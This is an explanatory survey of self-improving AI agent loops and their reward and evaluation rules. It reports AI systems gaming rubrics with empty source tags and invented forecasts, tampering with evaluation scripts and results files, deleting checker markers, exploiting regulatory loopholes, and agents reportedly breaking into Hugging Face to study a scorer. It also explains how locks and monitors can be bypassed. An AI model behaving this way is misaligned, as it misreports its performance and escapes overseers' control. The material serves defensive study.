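An anchor set is a fixed set of cases with trusted answers, against which the loop checks changes to its judging rules. Here it contains five clear failures and five good outputs. A language model, the "teacher", labels outputs by comparing them with the reference answers. The loop then picks the metric with the highest value of

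S = A_dev × A_train^w − λC.

A_dev is the metric's agreement with the labels on the anchor set. A_train is its agreement with the majority of the detectors on the unlabelled training outputs. C is the number of parts in the metric, and the constants w and λ set how much the last two terms matter.

The second term is needed because a metric could match ten labels by luck and behave erratically elsewhere. Suppose metric X matches all ten anchor labels but agrees with the detectors' majority on only half the training outputs, while metric Y matches nine labels and agrees with the majority on 80% of the outputs. If w is 1 and we ignore size, X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.72. Double Ratchet sets w to 1 for code and database queries, but to 0.25 for reports, because the detectors' consensus is weaker evidence there. With w at 0.25, the scores become about 0.84 and 0.85. The consensus can be wrong,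 and if most detectors miss a fault, a metric that catches it loses points for disagreeing with them.

In each round, the loop collects anchor failures that its metric passed and training outputs on which the detectors disagreed or gave no verdict. It groups these by type of fault, and a language model writes a detector for each recurring type. A new detector must flag at least half of its group and none of the known good outputs. If the group came from the anchor set, the loop can use the detector immediately. Otherwise, the detector runs on probation until it improves agreement with the anchor labels. The loop also removes detectors that add nothing to the metric.

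Two guards protect the choice of metric. The loop can't select a metric that gives no usable verdict on the anchor set, and it discards any metric that passes everything, fails everything or never gives a verdict. When the researchers removed these guards on the report task, the metric collapsed in all three runs. The loop chose a detector that almost never reported a fault, and the formula counted the missing verdicts as perfect agreement. The resulting metric passed 94% to 100% of the training outputs, compared with 75% to 83% with the guards on.

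Removing the rules for admitting and retiring detectors caused no such collapse. A bad detector matters only if the loop puts it into the metric, which the anchor set usually prevents, whereas a bad skill does harm whenever the agent retrieves it.

### Good skills from a poor metric

Double Ratchet uses its metric to train an agent, so the loop alternates between improving the metric and improving the agent's skills. The researchers compared it with a reference loop that learned skills in the same way but received the true test results or, for reports, the best available rubric. Double Ratchet's score gain was 106% of the reference loop's for Python code, 110% for database queries and 88% for reports.

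The retained improvement shows that practice makes the agent better, but not that the loop has found a good metric or that ten trusted cases can almost replace a full set of tests. The metric for database queries agreed with the true results only 50% of the time, no better than chance. The loops without anchor guards also produced agents that scored as well as the others, even though their metric for reports passed nearly everything.

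Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a plausible explanation. When the metric fails an attempt, the loop gives the agent the specific error text, which the agent can learn from even if the verdict is wrong. The metric matters more when someone uses it to choose which outputs to publish or which agents to deploy. An agent trained with the collapsed metric might work well, but the metric would approve almost any report.

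The measurements also have weaknesses. Each condition had three runs, and each percentage compares the best rounds of two loops, which favours lucky results. The paper describes the locked test as one that no loop reads, but the skill loop used it to decide when to undo a change. It rarely did so, and the effect on the results is probably small.

The metric's agreement with the truth depended heavily on the kind of fault. Early in the work on database queries, most failures were queries that wouldn't run, and agreement reached 85%. The researchers then gave the agent a full description of the database, which improved its queries. The remaining failures were queries that ran without error but returned wrong values. The fixed-rule detectors couldn't catch these, so agreement fell to 50% even though nobody had gamed the metric.

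### Tags in place of numbers

In the report task, the agent gamed the rubric. It wrote sections of analyst reports from evidence cards and had to tag each figure with its source. The rubric counted these tags. In the first runs, new skills raised the rubric score by 0.26, partly because the agent wrote tags in place of figures. In the best-scoring rounds, about 30% of the tags had no number beside them. The skills also led the agent to invent confident forecasts, which earned points for style.

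This was specification gaming of the rubric that people had supplied. The problem showed up when a stronger model outside the loop compared each report with one from before the skills evolved. The model judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a preference counted only if both verdicts agreed. It chose the old report in 88% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

The researchers added a detector for tags that should have had a number nearby but didn't, and rewrote the feedback that taught the agent how to use tags. In a new run, the share of tags without a value fell from about 30% to about 1%, and the rubric score rose to 0.85. But the outside judge's assessment hardly changed, because it objected to the tags themselves, which the task required and which later software would convert into readable references.

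The researchers therefore explained the format to the judge and had it compare the same reports again. The table shows how often the judge preferred the new reports, excluding ties.

| | Judge not told about the format | Judge told about the format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

Much of the 88% figure therefore came from the judge's misreading of the format. Once the judge was told the format, it still slightly preferred the gamed reports to the old ones, perhaps because the skills had also brought real improvements. The repair then raised the preference rate from 51.5% to 77.0%.

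A loop also should not rewrite its judge's instructions unsupervised after an unfavorable verdict. There were good reasons to do so in this case, because the task did require that format and the new instructions still counted missing values and invented figures as faults. But a loop optimizing only for a better verdict could have cited the required format and dropped the checks for missing values and invented figures.

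### An evaluator that stays fixed for an epoch

Double Ratchet continually looks for a better metric, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator only at set points. One frozen evaluator scores every agent in the period between these points, which Iacob and colleagues call an epoch. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor set of human decisions, such as grades for olympiad proofs or decisions to accept or reject papers.

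The anchor score determines whether a rival evaluator replaces the current one at the end of an epoch. It is a cautious estimate of an evaluator's success rate that accounts for how many cases it has judged. The search sets it to the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the results so far. An evaluator that was right on 9 of 10 cases scores about 0.64, and a current evaluator that was right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73. The current evaluator keeps its place, although its rival has the higher raw success rate.

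A new evaluator makes the old scores misleading. Suppose a lenient reviewer on the support desk approved 95% of one agent's answers, and its stricter replacement approves 60% of a better agent's answers. If the loop compares these scores directly, the worse agent wins. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore labels each score with the evaluators that influenced it and, when it replaces an evaluator, deletes the scores that evaluator influenced. It keeps scores from executable tests, as well as the agents and their outputs. The new evaluator rescores old outputs only when the search needs them.

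With deletion, the ranking of agents changed after a new evaluator replaced the old one, and it did not return to the old order. In a comparison run without deletion, the ranking hardly changed, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. The amount of rescoring stays manageable because the intervals between replacements grow. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, rescoring adds at most about twice the original number of evaluations.

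The paper also limits how much an unlucky choice can cost. Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor set, and suppose that the search estimates each candidate's Q with an error of at most η. If it picks the candidate with the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

This is because the old evaluator's estimate is at least Q(old) − η, the new evaluator's estimate is at least as high, and the new evaluator's true score is at most η below its own estimate. If the old evaluator scores 0.80 and estimates are accurate to within 0.03, its replacement scores at least 0.74. Such losses could add up over many replacements unless earlier evaluators stay among the candidates. If the search tests every candidate on the whole anchor set, η is zero and each replacement scores higher on that set.

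On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software problems, the best coding agent from this search passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluation. These results come from executable tests, so they are good evidence that an evolving reviewer can help where true answers also exist.

The results for writing are harder to interpret because automated reviewers judged the papers. A panel of four accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best writer and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search. The strictest reviewer accepted 5% and 1%, respectively. For proofs, a panel of three graders gave the best evolved agent an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. One of the graders came from the same evolutionary search as the agent. Without that grader, the evolved agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system averaged 4.08.

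Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct their reviewers' known bias toward machine-written papers. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human papers. After each replacement, they collected the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But nobody had established that the collected papers were bad, so a new reviewer could lose credit for accepting one that deserved it.

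### Repairing the reward during training

A judging rule can also fail gradually as a model trains on it. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this happens. The model learns to game the reward, it starts producing faults that the reward doesn't cover, or its answers all receive nearly the same score, which leaves it little to learn from.

EvoRS lets a language-model agent, the designer, revise the whole reward during training. The reward is a small program made of criteria, methods of scoring them and rules for combining the results, so the designer can do more than rewrite a rubric. Suppose a model starts to invent statistics. Adding "claims should have support" to a list of qualities may leave its average score high, but a separate penalty for invented figures would lower the score sharply.

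Every five training steps, the designer examines recent answers and their scores. If it finds a fault in the reward, it proposes several repairs. EvoRS then applies the old reward and each candidate to the same recent answers. It looks for the candidate that best corrects the fault while leaving the scores of sound answers unchanged and still separating better answers from worse ones. If no candidate improves on the old reward, EvoRS keeps it.

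The tests covered writing and role-play. Three language models judged the quality of the results. A separate audit, which the designer did not know about, checked for known patterns of reward hacking. The table shows the outcome for Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

| Reward used in training | Writing quality | Hacking in writing | Role-play quality | Hacking in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
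| No further training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.06% |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.43% |
| Rubric with criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.58% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.25% |

The methods differ little in writing quality, but the fixed rubric nearly doubled the rate of hacking in writing, while EvoRS slightly reduced it. In role-play, every alternative method left the model worse than before training. Adding criteria during training didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers let EvoRS change only its criteria, its role-play score fell to 61.2.

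Li and colleagues took the final reward from an EvoRS run and used it unchanged throughout a new run. The resulting model scored 60.6 on role-play, slightly below the untrained model. The final reward may have been fitted to faults that appear late in training, or frequent changes may make a reward harder to exploit. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. In either case, keeping only the final version of a loop's judging rules loses part of what made the loop work.

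The designer also limits what EvoRS can repair. It diagnoses the fault that the candidates should correct, and the candidates are then tested on recent answers. If the designer mistakes a new trick for good writing, no candidate will be designed to penalise it, and one that happens to do so may look worse because it lowers the scores of answers that seem sound.

### What an anchor set leaves unchecked

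An anchor set gives the loop a score that it can't raise by rewriting its metric, but the score covers only the cases in the set. Suppose a new scoring rule for the support desk wrongly approves an answer in 5% of tickets. If ten anchor tickets are a random sample, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them reveals the fault. With 100 tickets, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

Adding more cases helps much less when the agent invents a new kind of answer. In Double Ratchet, the anchor reports dated from before the skills evolved, so they probably contained no tags in place of numbers. A hundred similar reports would have missed the trick just as ten did. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller anchor sets and found that four reports led to about the same accuracy as ten, but the starting set of metrics already contained one that was close to the best the loop could find. A few cases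 can be enough to choose between known metrics without revealing faults that none of the metrics detects.

This is consistent with the experiment in which true answers for 1% of prompts prevented a collapse. Those prompts came from the same training as the rest, so a model that learned to fool the evaluator risked losing reward whenever a true answer was present. An old anchor set doesn't provide this protection if the agent's current work looks nothing like it.

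The trusted answers can also be wrong or too narrow. Human reviewers reject good papers, and an evaluator trained to match their decisions learns to repeat their mistakes. The bound on Q in the Red Queen Gödel Machine does not prevent this, because Q measures agreement with the anchor set, not the quality of the papers.

Zhang and colleagues state the limit: "Evolution expands coverage; it never creates ground truth." A loop can usefully flag an answer as a possible new anchor case when its detectors disagree about it. If the loop also supplies the label, it can choose the evidence for its own criterion, and the process becomes riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. The support desk can settle a disputed ticket by phoning the customer to ask whether the problem went away, but rewording the rubric can't provide that answer.

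## Putting the rules out of the loop's reach

An anchor set can check a loop only if the loop can't rewrite the trusted answers. The scorer and the results file need the same protection, so designers often keep all three in an immutable rule store, which the loop can use but not change. An engineer with the right permissions can still edit the files. Lenat did something similar when he moved part of Eurisko's code to where its heuristics couldn't change it.

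### What a lock consists of

The simplest measure is to make files read-only. The operators run the loop under an account that can read the scorer but not write to it. The operating system then blocks change C, which would have made the support desk's scorer count any reply as a solution. The account must not have administrator rights, because an administrator can lift the restriction. The setting that tells the harness which scorer to run needs the same protection, or the loop can point the harness to a different scorer.

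Making the scorer read-only doesn't prevent change D, which writes 100% into the results file. To stop D, the operators can run the evaluator as a separate process under its own account and let only that account write results. The agent submits its answers, and the evaluator scores them and saves the score. Separating the processes also keeps the agent's code from replacing the scoring function in memory, which it could do in a shared process without changing the file on disk.

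A hash check detects edits but does not prevent them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. Before each run, the harness compares the scorer's hash with a stored value. This exposes change C, but it misses edits made after the check or in a library that the scorer loads. Library edits matter in systems like the Red Queen Gödel Machine, where the agent and its reviewer share code. Hashes help little against change D, because a results file normally changes every round.

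An append-only history lets programs add entries but not alter or delete old ones. If the evaluator logs 50% and change D then adds an entry of 100%, both entries survive and an auditor can see the conflict. However, a selector that reads only the latest entry will still use the false one. The history also keeps earlier versions of the rules, which operators need to restore a clean version.

Finally, the harness can ignore the reported score and compute its own by running a clean copy of the scorer, kept outside the workspace, on the agent's answers. It passes only that score to the selector. Changes C and D can then stay in the workspace, but neither raises the score above 50%.

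| Measure | Change C: count any reply as a solution | Change D: write 100% into the results file |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only scorer | Prevented | Not prevented |
| Separate evaluator account that owns the scorer and results | Prevented | Prevented |
| Hash check before each run | Detected | Not detected |
| Append-only history | Old scorer recoverable | Conflicting entries visible |
| Score recomputed from a clean copy | Score stays at 50% | Score stays at 50% |

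None of these measures stops change B, which closes 20 unsolved tickets. B leaves the scorer and the results file intact, so a clean copy of the scorer gives it the same 70%. With every measure in place, C and D, which had the two most inflated scores, drop to 50%. Change A, the better lookup rule, is a real improvement but scores 60%, so the selector still picks B.

### A model from commercial computing

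These measures follow a pattern that *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) took from business practice. Most work on computer security at the time dealt with who may read secret data, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about whether their data is correct. UT Austin's *The Clark-Wilson Model* gives the example of a bank, where the funds at the start of the day, plus deposits and minus withdrawals, should equal the funds at the end.

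In the model, users can change protected data only by running approved procedures that keep the data consistent, such as one that transfers money between accounts in a single step. Separation of duties means, for example, that the person who certifies a procedure is not the person who runs it. The system must also identify every user and record every program run in a log that nobody can subvert.

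In a learning loop, the protected data are the scorer, the trusted answers and the recorded scores. The evaluator is the approved procedure for recording a score. The loop may propose a new agent, but it may not certify the evaluator or write the results. If the agent and the evaluator share an account, even the log becomes unreliable, because a reader can't tell which of them wrote an entry.

Running the evaluator under another account also has a precedent in this work. Unix's setuid permission lets a user run a program with the rights of the program's owner. *A comparison of type enforcement and Unix setuid implementation of well-formed transactions* (1990) examines setuid as one way to implement Clark and Wilson's approved procedures.

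The model could also partly address change B. The scorer reads each ticket's status, which the agent can set freely. If the status were protected data, the agent could close a ticket only through a procedure that required the customer to confirm that the problem was gone. The agent might still coax customers into confirming, perhaps with refunds.

A system can break Clark and Wilson's rules and still be reasonably safe. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions. It did not meet the rules, but it had a sensible policy that included separation of duties. They also described a dynamic form of separation, in which what people may do depends on what they have already done. A learning loop could use the same idea to stop a model from grading work under a rubric it had written.

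### Testing the locks separately

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured which kinds of cheating each lock stops. The benchmark gives an agent a machine-learning task in an editable workspace with a training script, an evaluation script, the data and a reference version of the metric. The agent proposes edits, and the harness applies them, trains a model and evaluates it. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

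The benchmark covers two ways to cheat. An agent can tamper with the evaluation so that it reports a better score, or it can let the training script read the test data. In the second case, called leakage, the evaluator still works correctly, but the model it measures was trained with access to the test data.

Atinafu and Cohen compared four settings. With no lock, the agent can cheat by editing the evaluation script or by reading test data during training. A scoring lock computes the score from clean scripts outside the workspace and records any change in the evaluation script's hash. The agent can still edit that script, but the edit no longer affects its score. A data lock blocks and logs any attempt by the training script to read test data. The full lock combines the two.

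The researchers first ran scripted attacks that tried both ways of cheating, with 120 episodes per setting for each of two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B. They then ran two ordinary agents for a total of 240 episodes per setting and model. The agents' instructions were to improve the metric and did not mention tampering or test data. The rates in the table were the same for both models.

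| Setting | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents' episodes compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring lock | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Data lock | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Full lock | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks were the ones the locks were designed to block, so the results mainly confirm that the locks work as built. They also show that neither lock can replace the other. For example, an operator who protects the scorer but leaves the test data readable still can't trust the score.

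The ordinary agents are better evidence of what happens without an attacker. They tampered with the evaluation in half of the episodes, and when nothing locked the scoring, the reported metrics were often clearly higher than the true ones. They never tried to read the test data. But the paper counts any patch to the evaluation script as an attempt to tamper, so some attempts may have been mistakes. The published rates also combine the two agents, so a rate of one half for both models could mean that one agent edited the script every time and the other never did. Both models are far weaker than current coding agents, and leakage may become more common as agents get better at finding useful files.

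A control agent that made no edits provided a check on false alarms. The detectors never flagged it for cheating, which is a fairly easy test because nothing had changed. But with no lock, its reported score differed from the reference score in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen label these cases inconclusive. At these rates, operators who treated every mismatch as tampering would get about 33 to 58 false alarms in a loop of 1,000 rounds.

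The full lock increased the control agent's median running time by about 2%. For the ordinary agents, the scoring lock and the full lock each added roughly 25% to 31%, because these agents triggered more evaluations and more trusted checks. The data lock alone added only a few percent. A loop could reduce the added time by recomputing scores only for versions that are about to become parents.

Each episode also started in a fresh copy of the workspace, so a bad edit could not affect the next episode. A learning loop can't reset everything, because it has to carry its improvements forward, but it can start each round with clean copies of everything except the agent's own files.

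### What HyperAgents leaves editable

In HyperAgents, Zhang and colleagues let the agent edit both the code that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes, including prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and the way it organises calls to the language model. They keep the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds and the choice of parents fixed. They say this is for safety, to prevent the agent from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. The agent's code also runs in a container with limits on time and memory and no general access to outside networks.

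Zhang and colleagues note that every system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware. They would like later versions to edit more of the loop, including the evaluation. In a preliminary test, they gave the agent control over a change rule, the choice of parents. The loop started by choosing parents at random. In each round, the most recently added agent supplied the code that chose the next parents, and new agents could rewrite this code.

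They ran each method five times and measured the average test score on paper review and robot reward design.

| How the loop chose parents | Test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| By a rule the agent could edit | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| By a fixed, handwritten rule | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, so the test shows that a loop can run with an editable selection rule but not that it benefits from one. In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with versions of a standard method called upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each version's score:

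w × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)).

N is the total number of children so far, n is the number produced from this version, and w sets how strongly the loop favours versions it has rarely tried. If N is 20, a version with no children gets a bonus of about 1.74w, and one with eight children gets about 0.58w.

Zhang and colleagues don't report that any agent used this access to cheat, but the design allows it. A new agent starts choosing the parents as long as its code runs, whatever its score. If it always chose itself, its child would inherit the same code, become the latest agent and choose itself too, so the lineage could continue indefinitely with poor scores. The evaluator would still find the best agent in the archive, so the main harm would be wasted rounds.

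### Gaming a rule that stays locked

Change B beats a locked scorer because the scoring rule has a gap. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied the same problem in written regulations. They call strategies that comply with a regulation's wording but defeat its purpose "societal hacking."

The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had later closed loopholes. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in invented worlds. In each system, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the regulation and the scoring rules and writes a plan. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions the plan involves and what score they would earn. Qwen trains on these scores but can't edit the regulation or the scoring.

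After each round, a language model turns every successful exploit into a patch that forbids it. The system adds the patches to the regulation and resumes the search. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing, and one that complies earns a bonus if it beats the best score so far.

On the historical regulations, the trained model's plans exploited loopholes covered by 61.25% of the removed amendments. Of the strategies it found, 90.85% matched at least one amendment. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Another model judged the matches and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

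Training probably accounts for only part of this result, because the historical loopholes are public knowledge and the model may have read about them. Without further training, the model covered 53.75% of the amendments when it wrote the same total number of plans in a single pass. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one (60.60% against 52.10%). The continued search after each patch is stronger evidence for societal hacking.

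Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first exploit, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

In five of the historical systems, they extended the search to 100 rounds.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Training step with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
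|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept appearing. Liu and colleagues found that many patches addressed the visible wording of an exploit and left its mechanism intact, so the model could adapt its plan to the patch and keep using the same trick. On the support desk, a similar patch might forbid the agent to close a ticket until the customer has replied. The agent could then ask a trivial question and close the ticket once the customer answers.

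Patching had some effect. In four of the five systems, no plan passed in the last round, and scores generally fell after their peak. The patches may have made exploits harder to find, or they may have become so restrictive that honest plans failed too. The pass rates alone don't show which happened.

Liu and colleagues present the study as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real-world harm, because the simulator simplifies how institutions work. They also did not test human review or formal checks of the rules. Still, the model found exploits without write access to the rules, even though the system issued a patch after each successful one. Few working loops are patched that quickly, so locking their rules is unlikely to be enough to prevent gaming.

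### Inputs and information outside the lock

Locking the scorer does not protect its inputs. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, one version of the agent deleted the markers that the checker looked for, even though the checker was hidden. A safer design would have the harness run the tools and write the log, so that the evidence comes from outside the agent.

Atinafu and Cohen's data lock monitors file access from within the episode's process, so it can miss reads by other programs that the process starts. Atinafu and Cohen suggest moving enforcement into the operating system or a stronger sandbox. Their locks also don't cover other ways to corrupt a result, such as altering the training data.

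Write protection doesn't keep a scorer secret either, and an agent may look for information about it elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Operators therefore have to limit what an agent can reach as well as what it can write.

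### Keeping a way to change the rule

Locking the rules also locks in any bad ones, and the loop can't repair a locked scorer even if one of its versions identifies the fault. In HyperAgents, the paper-review task rewards agreement with human reviewers' past decisions, including any biases in them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system will optimise a flawed benchmark and may make its effects worse. The fixed evaluator also gave the first agent 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, although the underlying model may have been able to judge papers. Part of the later improvement came from learning the format.

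Progress in HyperAgents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and evaluation may be why. They recommend periodically refreshing evaluation methods and combining them with held-out tests and human oversight.

Someone outside the loop therefore needs to be able to change the locked rules, preferably faster than legislators change laws. In a single training run of the drug-patent simulation, the model found a series of loopholes. The first patch for these loopholes matched a limit that the United States enacted in 2003, the next ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026.

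To replace a scorer safely, the operators can add the new version to the append-only history, store its hash and rescore the agents still eligible for selection. The stored hash needs as much protection as the scorer, because anyone who can change the hash can make an altered scorer pass the check. Under separation of duties, someone other than the person who wrote the new scorer should approve it.

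## Testing a proposed rule change before it is kept

A lock stops the loop from tampering with its scorer, but the loop must still edit its working rules, and any edit could make the agent worse. An acceptance test checks each proposed change before it enters the rule store. The harness applies the change to a copy of the agent, runs the old and new versions on comparable tasks, and scores both the same way. It saves the change only if the new version does well enough.

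A proposed change must be scored under the rules that were in force before it. Change C on the support desk loosens the scorer, so under the old rules it still scores 50%, the same as the starting agent.

A test that keeps every change that doesn't lower the score would therefore keep C. The damage would come in later rounds, when the loop used the new scorer to select agents and chose one that sends every customer a canned acknowledgement. To catch this before keeping C, the harness could run two copies of the loop for several rounds, one with C and one without, and score the resulting agents by the old rule. The agent from the copy without C might solve 60 tickets, while the agent from the copy with C might solve none.

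### Forecasting what a change will lead to

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a forecast of this kind on small reinforcement-learning agents. Their method, MCVL, puts into practice the idea of scoring the future with the present reward function. The agents learn from a store of past transitions, each of which records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the situation that followed. An ordinary agent of this type saves every transition. MCVL treats each new one as a proposed change:

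1. The agent compares the reward it received with the reward its own model predicted. If the two nearly match, it saves the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself. One trains on the existing store and the other on the store plus the new transition, both for the same number of updates.
3. Both copies act from the same starting states for a fixed number of steps.
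4. The agent scores their behaviour with its current return estimator, which stays frozen during the comparison.
5. It saves the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

The estimator scores a run of n steps as

G = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ), summed over t = 0 to n − 1.

R is the learned reward model, applied to each situation s and action a. Q is the agent's estimate of the total reward after the run, and γ discounts later steps as before.

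The researchers used four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a way to earn false reward.

| Environment | Intended task | Source of false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box up | A cell that pays 5 while the agent keeps moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | No penalty for crossing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
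| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area | A switch that makes rocks worth 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | A hidden button that pays 50 if the arm stays over it |
| Ant | Walk forward | A sensor that fails when the robot hits the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A sensor that fails when the robot runs with its front end low |

The ordinary learners exploited these faults. Over ten runs in each environment, MCVL performed the intended task about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

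The forecast was essential. In Box Moving, a variant that compared the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. One update rarely changes what the agent does, and by the time its behaviour changes, its value estimates are already higher for the hack. Change C is hard to catch for a similar reason, since the agent's first answers under the new scorer are the same as before.

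MCVL also needs a starting dataset without hacks, because otherwise its estimator would learn to value them. For the grid worlds, this data came from versions without the false reward. Random movements were enough for the robots, because they rarely triggered the faults. In Box Moving, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner without initial training on such data, but every run avoided the hack after 300 steps of it.

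The clean data may have provided most of the protection. When the researchers removed the test and froze the reward model after the initial training, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. Its performance collapsed in Absent Supervisor, so the test helped there. The comparison isn't fair in Tomato Watering, because MCVL also had a world model whose predictions the bucket couldn't distort.

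Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimator is within ε of the true return for both copies, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. This guarantee doesn't help if the estimator already values the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game, a reward model that had learned to value the points along the track would let the agent keep circling. Change B, which closes unsolved tickets, would pass for the same reason. The forecasts also made training the robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

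### How large a gain is enough

A test of a working rule can cover only a sample of the tickets that the agent will face, and a change that repairs some failures may break something else. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when a loop can safely adopt such a change. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails, and let L be the number of points that the change adds to the overall score through those tasks. On the tasks that the agent already does well, suppose the success rate moves up or down by at most δ on average. Then

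J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ,

where J is the expected score over all users' tasks. The loop can adopt the change if L is greater than (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose the support agent fails half its tickets and a new rule solves 20% of those, which adds 10 points to the overall score. If the success rate on the other half changes by 6 points on average, then in the worst case every change is a loss, which lowers the overall score by 3 points. The new agent is then at least 7 points better.

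The loop has only estimates of these quantities, so the paper's validation rule subtracts a margin for error. If the estimate of L could be off by 3 points and the estimates of δ and Z by 2 points each, the guaranteed gain is

0.10 − 0.03 − (0.50 + 0.02) × (0.06 + 0.02) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points. Had the repair added 7 points instead of 10, the result would be slightly negative and the loop would reject the change.

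A second result covers loops that generate a pool of N independent candidates and choose among those that pass. Let P be the chance that a candidate meets the target, and P⁺ the chance that it does so by a wide enough margin for the test to confirm it. Let β be the chance that at least one of the error margins is too small. The probability R that the loop adopts a candidate that meets the target satisfies

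(1 − β)[1 − (1 − P⁺)ᴺ] ≤ R ≤ 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ.

With 50 candidates, P = 5%, P⁺ = 2% and β = 5%, R is between about 60% and 92%. A larger pool raises both limits if P⁺ stays the same, but that requires more test data because β covers the whole pool.

These guarantees assume a fixed language model, a fixed scoring rule and users whose requests don't change in response to the agent. The test tasks must be a fair sample of those requests, and the loop needs fresh reference data each time it adopts a change. The theory therefore applies to a loop that edits its working rules, but not to one that edits its judging rules.

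It also offers little protection when the score can differ from the true value of a result. If they can differ by up to ε, the guaranteed gain falls by 2ε. Change B earns full marks for a ticket that is worth nothing, so ε is 1 and no gain is guaranteed.

The validation rule can also be too cautious. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, a loop produced 288 proposed changes and tested them on 48 tasks in each of four settings, and only two passed. More extensive tests on other tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% met the target, depending on how the loop generated them. One rejected change raised the score on those tasks by at least 5.6 points (95% confidence bound). With so few test tasks, a strict rule can discard most of the improvements a loop finds.

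### Why the best of many tests misleads

Suppose the support desk tests 100 edits, none of which has any effect, each on its own random sample of 100 tickets. The agent truly solves half of all tickets, so its score averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best edit therefore appears to be

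2.51 × 5 ≈ 12.5 points

better than the original agent. With 10 edits the apparent gain would be about 7.7 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 16.2. Such a lucky edit would usually outrank change A, the better lookup rule, whose real gain was 10 points.

Even if every edit is tested on the same 100 tickets, some will still score well by chance, because a language model's output varies from run to run. The loop can also fit its rules to those particular tickets.

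A confirmation run on fresh tickets corrects for a lucky first result. The edit that seemed 12.5 points better has no real effect, so its expected gain on new tickets is zero. But the check becomes unreliable if the loop can keep sending candidates until one passes. If passing requires a 10-point gain, a useless edit has about a 2.3% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 30 useless edits passes is about 50%. Operators can limit the number of confirmation runs and return only "pass" or "fail", which gives the loop less information to fit its rules to.

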